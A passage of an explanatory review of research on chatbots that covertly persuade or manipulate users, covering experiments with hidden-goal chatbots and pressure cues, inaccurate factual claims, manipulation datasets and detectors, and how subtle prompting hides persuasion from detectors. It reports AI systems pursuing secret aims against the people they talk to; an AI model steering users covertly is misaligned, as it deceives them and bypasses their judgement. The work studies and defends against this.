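Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read a set of cards whose arguments favoured one side.
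- **Covert goal.** Participants exchanged at least five messages each way with a chatbot, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It had secret instructions to move them towards one side, but without inventing information or deceiving them.
- **Covert goal with cues.** The chatbot had the same kind of goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.

In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two food supplements. Afterwards they gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. At the end, they learned that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

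The researchers counted the cues with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label text. They tested it on two sets of replies. The first contained clear examples labelled by two to five outside professors. On this set, 94.8% of the judge's labels were correct. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its detections were correct.

The second set contained harder cases, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge's labels matched those of human raters only 57.3% of the time on this set. That figure understates agreement on ordinary replies, because the set left out every reply that obviously contained no cue. People also disagreed with one another about the hard cases, so these may have no settled answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople.

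The researchers counted cues only in policy conversations because they had tested the judge only on those. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies written under an instruction to use them and in 8.8% of replies written without it. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common.

Even a few false alarms could distort these figures, because most replies contain no cue. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of clean replies and missed no cues, a true rate of 5% would be measured as 8.8%, and a true rate of about 27% as 30.3%. The instruction would then have made cues more than five times as common, rather than 3.4 times as calculated from the raw figures.

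The only comparison with an honest adviser comes from policy conversations that the researchers simulated, with a second language model playing the participant. In some of these, the chatbot's sole task was to help the participant decide.

| Chatbot's instructions | Replies with a cue, real participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a covert goal and use cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
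| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

In the simulated conversations, pressure cues were found in 22.3% of replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal and 1.9% of replies from the chatbot that was simply helping, a likelihood ratio of about 12. That would make these cues quite a strong sign that a chatbot is taking sides. The exact ratio is doubtful, because simulated participants drew out more than twice as many cues as real ones, and a few false alarms could account for most of the 1.9%. Even in these conversations, more than three quarters of the replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal had no cues.

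### Whether more pressure changed more minds

The researchers counted people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards as changing their belief if they switched sides. People who began neutral or on the same side counted if they strengthened their view by moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
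| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The policy results are the most informative because the cues were counted only there. The instruction to use the cues made them appear more than three times as often, but the share of people who switched sides rose by only about 3 percentage points, and the share who strengthened their view by about 1. Neither difference was statistically significant. The cues may still have had an effect, since by a rough calculation the data on switching are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 10 points.

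The instruction made a significant difference to three of the other outcomes: strengthened views in finance and both outcomes in health. But the cues may not have caused these differences. People rated the health chatbot as more helpful and more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78) when it was told to use cues. Without that instruction, it was no better than the cards at getting people to switch and worse at strengthening their views. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its script on health, so being told to use cues may simply have made it livelier.

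The instruction made no significant difference to what people did on any of the three topics. In the policy studies, for instance, 40% signed a petition for the chatbot's side after talking to the chatbot told to use cues, and 39% did after talking to the other chatbot. The figure for the cards was 34%.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their beliefs when a conversation contained a particular cue. People were less likely to do so when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other people or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue was significantly related to whether people acted.

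These correlations were small, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. With at least four cues and four outcomes, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The direction of causation is also unclear. People might resent a guilt trip and become harder to persuade. Or chatbots might use fear and guilt more when someone keeps disagreeing, which would produce the correlations even if the cues put no one off. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign which single cue a chatbot uses and when.

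Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or benign. The researchers applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

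They measured the size of each person's shift regardless of its direction, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's advice would count the same as someone who took it. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, on financial and emotional decisions, that did measure direction. People moved towards harmful options, and a chatbot with only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as one that also used explicit psychological strategies.

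### Facts and their accuracy

The number of factual claims a chatbot makes is a better guide to how persuasive it will be. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Some were to use a technique such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values, another was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and a basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible.

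The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values persuaded less than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening sympathetically and exchanging personal experiences. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

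The study didn't compare facts with guilt trips or false deadlines, so it can't show that those would have done worse. It also randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, which leaves some doubt about whether the claims themselves persuaded people. But other changes that made the models more persuasive, such as extra training in persuasion, also tended to increase the number of claims.

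They also tended to make the claims less accurate. A language model with access to web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% of claims as accurate under the other instructions and 62% when GPT-4o had been told to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the proportion rated accurate fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

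Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined chatbot would therefore make roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

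The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the claims persuade. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion, and knowing how many were false did not improve the prediction. A persuader could therefore, in principle, get much the same effect with enough accurate claims.

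A later set of experiments supports the link between persuasion and the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of people. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

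The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at detecting false claims, as the proportion of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The chatbots were more persuasive than the humans, but not because they sounded surer of themselves, since they used fewer boosters, though also fewer hedges. Among people contacted again, typically ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

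In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), a chatbot and professional fundraisers each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised about 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers. But people also rated it higher for stirring their emotions and making them expect to regret not giving. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about the chatbot more highly. If the ratings are right, though, a message can create pressure with facts alone. Telling someone how many meals £1 would buy informs them, but it can also make keeping the £1 feel worse.

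### Techniques in ordinary chats

The chatbots in these experiments were all instructed to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied chatbots that had not been asked to persuade. They took 40 questions from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another language model labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

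It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, but the techniques it counted include encouragement and logical appeals, which aren't necessarily manipulative. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies. It is difficult to answer a question without giving a reason, and most people would want a chatbot to give one. Framing, which means presenting information in a particular light, was second at 34.3% and may or may not be manipulative.

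People used pressure more than the chatbots did. The researchers labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts and found techniques in 63.4% of them. Negative emotional appeals were about 10 percentage points more common among people than among the chatbots. People also used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the chatbots' replies.

| Technique | Chatbots | People on Reddit |
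|---|---|---|
| Any of the 40 techniques | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Threats | None found | Found in some comments |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because popular Reddit comments may be short or jokey, and the chatbots were talking to simulated users. The labels for rare techniques are also less reliable. Two experts who labelled a sample of chatbot replies agreed well overall, with an agreement score of 0.85, but this fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally.

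When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, they mostly did more of what they were already doing. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18 percentage points. But replies that encouraged users to reflect on the matter themselves fell from about 21% to 3.7%, so they were almost six times as common when the model had no instruction to persuade. The absence of such encouragement is only weak evidence that a model was told to persuade, since most replies in both groups lacked it.

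### Misleading people without pressure

A frightening message can be accurate, like a warning about smoking, and a calm list of facts can leave people worse informed than before. Public discussion, however, often treats facts as the opposite of manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which summarises the DeepMind research for a general audience, contrasts two easier cases, an AI model that gives people facts to make a good decision about their health and one that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

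Suppose Carl drops the guilt and the deadline and sends Nadia a polite message containing 22 claims about the café, its customers and the local economy. Seven of the claims are wrong, as in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) projected. If Nadia checks three at random, she has about a 30% chance of finding no errors, and she might then trust the other 19. Software that looked only for pressure cues would not flag the message.

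Correcting the seven errors might not help much if Carl had chosen only facts that favoured the café. The chatbots that were told to be truthful while arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief in the same way. A speaker who doesn't mean to mislead can still do harm with good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither person knows the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

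Pressure cues are still worth looking for, even if they turn out to change few minds. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harm a manipulator does by causing a bad outcome and the harm of trying to bypass someone's judgement. Nadia, for example, may keep her savings and still spend a month believing she let down a friend who sat with her in hospital.

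## How markers are labelled and detected in conversational text

One person can read a conversation closely for guilt trips and hidden premises. A messaging company, or a researcher comparing chatbots, may have many thousands of conversations to check and needs software to do it. Most projects that build such software follow the same steps:

1. Choose a taxonomy, which is a list of the things to look for.
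2. Collect dialogues that might contain them.
3. Ask people to label the dialogues.
4. Measure how well those people agree.
5. Train a model on the labels, or write a prompt for an existing model.
6. Test the model on dialogues it hasn't seen.

Many of the difficulties start with the labels. A detector with 80% accuracy matches the human labels 80% of the time, which is useful only if those labels are right.

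### What the taxonomies cover

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern that several later projects followed. Its taxonomy draws on the psychologist George Simon's work on manipulative people. It has a yes-or-no label for whether a dialogue contains manipulation, 11 labels for techniques such as intimidation, playing the victim and feigning innocence, and five for vulnerabilities that manipulators exploit, such as low self-esteem.

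In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted ten techniques into two groups. Logic, evidence, personal stories and questions that prompt reflection count as rational persuasion. Negative emotional appeals, othering, scarcity, social conformity, and appeals to authority or the status quo count as manipulation. This gives annotators clear rules, but some are debatable. Appeals to authority include using an authority's opinion to justify a claim, so telling someone that 97% of experts accept a claim would seem to count as manipulation, even though stating plainly where experts stand is one of the better remedies for false balance.

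The taxonomy in *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with 58 social influence techniques in nine categories. They include humour, gratitude and flattery, so a speaker who uses one isn't necessarily manipulating anyone.

None of these lists has a category for presuppositions or for confidence that grows without evidence. SITT's category for biased presentation of information is close to false balance, but otherwise the lists mostly cover pressure and social tactics. A detector built on them could miss a presupposition like the one in the plumber's question about whether the customer complained about being overcharged.

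### Where the dialogues come from

Researchers usually filter conversations before people label them, because manipulation is uncommon and labellers would otherwise spend most of their time on harmless conversations. Wang and colleagues started with 220,579 exchanges from film scripts. They searched for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me", and trained a small model to find more candidates. College students then labelled 4,876 dialogues, and the researchers kept 4,000 of them.

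To get less theatrical material, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, drew 102,000 dialogues from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos. They searched these with a language model and the phrases from MentalManip, then added some dialogues that the search hadn't flagged. The resulting dataset, ReaMent, contains 5,000 labelled dialogues.

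Other projects took conversations from settings where manipulation is likely. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, built MultiManip from *Survivor*, a reality series whose contestants scheme against one another in groups. Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIM*, collected American courtroom conversations for the LegalCon dataset. Some come from the Supreme Court, and others from television programmes such as *The People's Court*, which the researchers describe as staged.

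Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) generated the conversations in *ChatbotManip* by instructing a chatbot to manipulate a simulated user, persuade the user or simply help, so they knew what it was supposed to do. Annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate. In the rest, the chatbot may have failed to follow the instruction or followed it too subtly for the annotators to notice. Chatbots told only to be persuasive also often used gaslighting and stirred up fear.

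Filtering saves work, but it over-represents manipulators who use familiar lines. It also makes manipulation look far more common than it is. About 70% of the dialogues in MentalManip and 68% of those in ReaMent are labelled "manipulative", but these figures don't measure how common manipulation is in films or web videos in general.

### How well people agree

Raw agreement can be misleading. Two people who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with a score called kappa, or with the similar alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

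kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Three people labelled each dialogue in ReaMent, and all three agreed on 67% of the dialogues. The vote counts imply that pairs of annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on average. About 65% of all votes were "yes", so two annotators would have agreed 54.6% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.781 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or 0.52.

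| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film scripts | 4,000 dialogues | Manipulation, 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | 0.60 |
| MultiManip | Reality television | 220 dialogues | Manipulation, 11 techniques | 0.43 |
| ReaMent | Web videos | 5,000 dialogues | Manipulation | 0.52 |
| LegalCon | Real and televised courts | 1,063 conversations | Manipulation, main manipulator, 11 techniques | 0.68, 0.59 and 0.41 |
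| ChatbotManip | Simulated chats | 553 conversations | Manipulation, specific tactics | – |
| SafePersuasion | Reddit comments | 1,887 comments | Rational persuasion or manipulation, 10 techniques | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| SITT | 488 MentalManip dialogues and 258 others | 746 dialogues | 58 techniques in 9 categories | Checkers upheld 87% of sampled labels on average |

Where the table gives one score for a dataset with several kinds of label, the score is for whether manipulation is present.

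The highest agreement scores come from researchers labelling their own data. The two people who labelled SafePersuasion were among its authors. They labelled six rounds of 50 comments and discussed their disagreements for one to three hours after each round. They scored 0.69 and 0.71 in the last two rounds, then each labelled half of the remaining comments alone. Such discussion makes labels more consistent, but not necessarily more correct, since two people can learn each other's habits. The students who labelled the films, *Survivor* and the web videos agreed less.

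ReaMent's annotators also had to match at least 85% of the existing labels on 100 film dialogues before they could take part. This screened out careless people, but may also have excluded thoughtful ones who disagreed with the earlier annotators about what manipulation is.

People agree much better when the question is narrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), raters looked for particular tactics in companion chatbots' farewell messages, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 for each of six apps. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) used a similarly concrete question for 630 simulated conversations, which was whether the user had asked for the product recommendation the chatbot gave. A reader can usually answer that from the transcript.

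### Direct prompting

The simplest detector is an LLM judge that receives a dialogue and a question, such as whether the dialogue contains manipulation. Google DeepMind uses such a judge to detect pressure cues. *CogManip* (2026) uses one to look for 15 manipulation strategies in 13 models' conversations, but acknowledges that judging covert strategies "inherently involves subjective interpretation". Researchers sometimes add a few labelled examples to the prompt or tell the model to reason step by step.

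Accuracy is the share of all dialogues that a detector labels correctly. Precision is the share of the dialogues it flags as manipulative that are manipulative, and recall is the share of manipulative dialogues that it finds. Gao and colleagues tested several large models with direct prompts. The top row below, calculated from their data, gives the scores of a detector that labels every dialogue manipulative.

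| Detector | Web video: accuracy | Web video: precision | Web video: recall | Film: accuracy | Court: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.3% | 70.3% | 100% | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 70.9% | 72.6% | 94.5% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7% | 74.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 63.0% |

An accuracy of 71% is less impressive when compared with the top row. GPT-5 Chat found nearly all the manipulative web-video dialogues, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 85% of the harmless ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. In the courtroom conversations, it missed more than half of the manipulation but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the rest. Testing it on one kind of conversation would therefore have given little idea of how it would behave on the other.

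These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tests were also easier because they included only dialogues on which all the annotators agreed or, for LegalCon, a majority did. When Wang and colleagues restored the disputed film dialogues, the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with examples, fell from 72.4% to 67.2%.

On SafePersuasion, GPT-4.1 was 73.1% accurate with a direct prompt and 74.9% accurate with examples. Labelling every comment rational would have been 62% accurate, so GPT-4.1 can tell the two kinds apart moderately well. With examples, its precision was 65.7% and its recall 72.2%. Telling it to reason step by step didn't help.

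Naming the technique is harder than noticing that something is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo gave exactly the right set of techniques for only 11% of film dialogues with a direct prompt and 22% with examples. For SITT, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.45 for the nine categories and 0.31 for the 58 techniques. It never correctly identified 11 of the techniques in the Polish version or 14 in the English one.

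### Summarising intent before classifying

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, tried to make the model consider what each speaker wanted. Their method makes three requests:

1. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises the first speaker's intent.
2. It reads the dialogue again and summarises the second speaker's intent.
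3. It receives the dialogue with both summaries and decides whether manipulation is present.

The model reads the whole dialogue each time because one person's intent often shows only in how they respond to the other. Ma and colleagues compared the method with simpler prompts by running GPT-4 on about 880 film dialogues.

| Prompt | Missed manipulation | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
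|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 187 | 96 | 67.7% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| With examples | 180 | 94 | 68.7% | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 159 | 101 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 73.7% |
| Intent-aware | 130 | 110 | 72.6% | 81.2% | 78.5% |

Intent-aware prompting missed 57 fewer manipulative dialogues than the direct prompt but raised 14 more false alarms. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so answering "yes" every time would have been about 69% accurate. Of the two prompts, only the intent-aware one was more accurate than that.

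Part of the gain came from the model flagging more dialogues, whether or not they were manipulative. With the direct prompt, it flagged 69% of manipulative dialogues and about 35% of the others. With the intent-aware prompt, it flagged 79% and about 41%. The likelihood ratio of a flag was about 1.9 with both prompts, so a flag was no stronger evidence of manipulation than before. The absence of a flag became better evidence that a dialogue was not manipulative, as its likelihood ratio fell from about 0.48 to 0.36.

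Ma and colleagues also checked the summaries on 50 manipulative dialogues and found that 82% identified the right manipulator. This is encouraging, but the check included no honest conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly infers a hidden motive when asked what a speaker really wants. Such errors might explain the extra false alarms.

The benefit doesn't seem to carry over to small models. When Gao and colleagues tried intent-aware prompting on the film dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 46.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini's from 70.0% to 66.4%. Sheshanarayana and colleagues had more success when they combined intent summaries with several copies of a small model trained on courtroom dialogues. Each copy had its own job, such as identifying the manipulator or finding evidence. Accuracy at detecting manipulation rose from 60.9% with a direct prompt to 73.1%, but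 the summaries alone raised it only to 66.7%, the same as adding a few examples.

Khanna and colleagues prompt a model to start from behaviour instead of intent. The model first lists what each person says and does, including contradictions between the two, and then infers what attitudes this behaviour suggests. On the *Survivor* dialogues, this prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy at naming techniques from 27% to 42%.

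### Fine-tuning with distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples. Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on text generated by a large "teacher" model. Gao and colleagues combined the two, using Llama 3 70B as the teacher and much smaller models as students.

They first enlarged the training set by having the teacher blend pairs of dialogues with the same label into new ones that should also have that label. In a sample of 200 new dialogues, at least two of three human evaluators judged the label correct for 186.

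The teacher then explained the labels. Explaining why a guilt trip is manipulative is fairly easy, but an explanation of why a friendly chat isn't tends to list what is absent, and a student learns little from that. So Gao and colleagues also had the teacher write a wrong explanation for each dialogue and then criticise it, which gives the student something more specific to learn from.

Training had three phases:

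1. The student practises criticising wrong explanations, giving a judgement with an explanation, and giving a bare "yes" or "no".
2. It drops the criticism and practises the other two tasks.
3. It practises only the bare judgement.

One student model, MiniCPM3-4B, reached 79.7% accuracy on the web-video dialogues with the phases in this order and 75.1% with the order reversed. Leaving out the invented dialogues lowered its accuracy to 76.0%.

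Results for another student, Phi-3.5-mini, allow a comparison of all three approaches on the same model.

| Method | Web video: accuracy | Web video: precision | Web video: recall | Film: accuracy | Court: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 71.7% | 72.9% | 95.1% | 70.0% | 55.8% |
| Intent-aware prompt | 68.3% | 79.6% | 73.7% | 66.4% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.5% | 76.7% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 59.1% |
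| Fine-tuning with the full distillation method | 81.2% | 89.5% | 83.1% | 76.8% | 86.1% |

The distilled model is small enough to run cheaply, and it beat GPT-5 Chat on all three datasets. But Gao and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test portions, so the test dialogues came from the same source as the training ones and had been through the same filters. A model can do well on such a test by learning the peculiarities of a dataset. In LegalCon, for example, a model might score well largely by learning to tell a Supreme Court hearing from a television show, if annotators found manipulation more often in one than in the other. A better test would train the model on web videos and evaluate it on something else, such as text messages between friends.

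### Why detectors fail

Film characters often make their schemes more obvious than real people do, since an audience has to follow the plot. The web-video dialogues contain more hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 12 percentage points less accurate on them than on the film dialogues. The different annotators may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason not to expect film results to hold elsewhere.

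Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity and general nastiness for manipulation. Of 899 film dialogues that all three annotators considered harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312, and the much smaller Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Further training on datasets of toxic speech didn't notably improve the models. This makes sense because people can be rude while being open about what they want, and Carl can ask Nadia for her savings politely.

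Subtler manipulation may depend on features that a search for nasty language misses. In one scene from an *X-Men* script, a character urges Wolverine to join a fight for the survival of mutants and adds, "I know you understand that." The factive verb "know" presupposes that Wolverine already agrees. A student model trained with an ordinary distillation method detected no manipulation, while the one trained with Gao and colleagues' method identified the assumption of agreement.

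Missing context affects people as well as models. The web-video dialogues average 80 words and fewer than four turns, and Kong and colleagues' Reddit comments are single messages of at most 200 characters. An annotator who sees so little can't tell whether a premise came up earlier, whether a deadline is real or whether a reproach is fair. Longer extracts would provide some of the missing context, but they give annotators and models more to keep track of.

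The hardest problem is guessing intent, which many labels require. MentalManip and ReaMent both define mental manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". By that definition, Mike manipulated Janice into cancelling her trip if he wanted to spare himself worry, but not if he cared only about her safety. Two careful annotators could disagree about him without either making a mistake, and a better model would not settle which label is right.

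### Whether AI-written persuasion is easier to detect

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested whether software finds persuasion more easily in AI-written text than in human writing. They began with news paragraphs, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit arguments that people had labelled as persuasive. Four language models then produced new versions by paraphrasing the text, making its persuasion subtler or stronger, or writing freely from a one-sentence summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages.

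Four models then tried to separate persuasive from non-persuasive texts. The answer depended on what the writer model had been asked to do.

| Version of the text | Average change in F1 from human writing, English | F1 of GPT-4.1 Mini on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | – | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased | −0.7% | 0.70 |
| Subtler | −20.4% | 0.40 |
| Stronger | +5.3% | 0.81 |
| Written freely from a summary | +9.8% | 0.90 |

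Models seem to overdo persuasion by default, which makes it easy to spot, but a one-line request for subtlety is enough to hide much of it. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The drop in performance varied by detector, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.65 on the subtler news texts.

The Reddit arguments were difficult to classify regardless of who wrote them. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labelled every text persuasive would have an F1 of 0.67. None of the four models exceeded that score on the human-written arguments.

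The subtler texts may have been harder to detect because they were no longer persuasive. Two annotators checked 400 of the AI-written English texts and judged that nearly 98% were persuasive and followed the instructions. But nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds, and if the subtler ones had less effect, failing to detect them would matter less. The study also covers persuasion in general, including honest persuasion, so it doesn't directly show how well software would detect AI-written manipulation.

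Modzelewski and colleagues then compared 196 linguistic features in 1,500 human-written English texts and their AI-written counterparts. The AI versions generally used a wider range of content words, repeated themselves less and contained fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". They also had more commas and dashes, and fewer inverted sentences. These differences may reflect how AI models write about anything, since the researchers didn't try to separate persuasive style from AI style in general.

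Differences between the versions are more informative about persuasion. The stronger texts had more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best", and the freely written ones had more commands. The subtler texts used "might" and plain statements more often. This makes hedges a less reliable sign of honesty, because a model may add them to disguise persuasion. A detector that looked for boosters and forceful language would classify such a text as harmless.

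### Whether detected manipulation predicts belief change

In Shen and colleagues' study of everyday advice, the correlation between a detector's verdict and how far beliefs shifted was −0.02 for the MentalManip prompt and 0.04 for the *CLAIM* prompt, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was correlated more strongly, at 0.14, which is still weak.

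Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the prompts from the earlier projects, so their result applies more to the questions those projects ask than to the best models trained to answer them. Still, there is little reason to expect a better detector to predict belief change, since a clumsy guilt trip is manipulative even if it doesn't change what the person believes.

The researchers then had four models predict belief change directly. They gave each model the conversation, the belief in question and the person's starting position on a 100-point scale, and the model predicted the person's final position. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were still off by 14 points on average. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little consistent difference.

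Those correlations aren't quite comparable with the much weaker ones for the detectors. The detectors had to match the size of the shift regardless of direction, while the models' predictions included direction. The models also had each person's starting position as input. Someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to move up, so part of the models' success may come from the starting position rather than the conversation.

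GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate (0.54) when the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim and tailored its advice to the person. All four models scored lowest (0.18 to 0.34) when the advice was tailored but the aim was benign. Shen and colleagues suggest that the harmful strategy was easier to recognise. If so, predictions may be least accurate when influence is subtle.

### Why most alarms can be false

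Suppose a messaging service scans 10,000 conversations, 1% of which are manipulative, with a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the manipulative conversations and 90% of the others.

- Of the 100 manipulative conversations, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 honest ones, it wrongly flags 990.
- It therefore raises 1,080 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are correct.

The rule for updating odds gives the same answer. An alarm is nine times as likely for a manipulative conversation as for an honest one, so it raises the odds of manipulation from 1/99 to 9/99, a probability of about 8%.

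No detector described here has been shown to be that good on everyday conversation. Phi-3.5-mini, trained with the full distillation method, flagged 392 of 472 manipulative web-video dialogues and 46 of 199 harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. In that test, 89.5% of its alarms were correct because 70% of the dialogues were manipulative. If only 1% had been manipulative, about 3.5% of its alarms would have been correct.

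Wang and colleagues saw something similar while building MentalManip. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 79% on the finished test set, where manipulation was common. But when they ran it on the unfiltered film dialogues and checked 1,378 that it flagged, only 464 (34%) were manipulative.

If 1% of conversations are manipulative, a detector that finds 90% of them must flag fewer than one in a hundred honest conversations for half of its alarms to be correct. Requiring two detectors to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 45% if each were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. But models trained on similar labels are likely to misclassify the same conversations, such as a blunt argument between friends.

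False alarms matter more or less depending on how the flags are used. Gao and colleagues recommend that people oversee such systems and use them only to support decisions. A reviewer who reads the 1,080 flagged conversations will see 90% of the manipulation with about a ninth of the work of reading every conversation. If software automatically warned users during a chat, about eleven in twelve warnings would be wrong.

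## How often people notice that they are being steered

Most people who talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim don't report noticing it. In two experiments that measured this, 8% to 29% did, depending on the task and how the chatbot behaved. These figures mean little unless we also know how many people report a hidden aim in an honest chatbot. They also don't show whether the people who noticed were harder to influence.

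### What counts as noticing

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy, and the company behind it has secretly told it to promote one brand. It praises that brand and lists faults only in the others. A researcher could find out whether Ruth

- noticed any influence, such as a feeling that the chatbot was pushing something
- could name its direction, by saying which brand it was pushing
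- could identify the technique, by saying that it criticised only the rivals.

She could do one of these without the others, such as recognising flattery without working out what it was for. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, quote someone who felt that a chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

The way researchers ask also affects the answer. With an open question, such as "What did you think of the assistant?", they identify only the people who bring the subject up themselves. A direct question, such as "Was it biased?", can make people suspect bias they hadn't thought about.

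### Why a suspicious person isn't always a better detector

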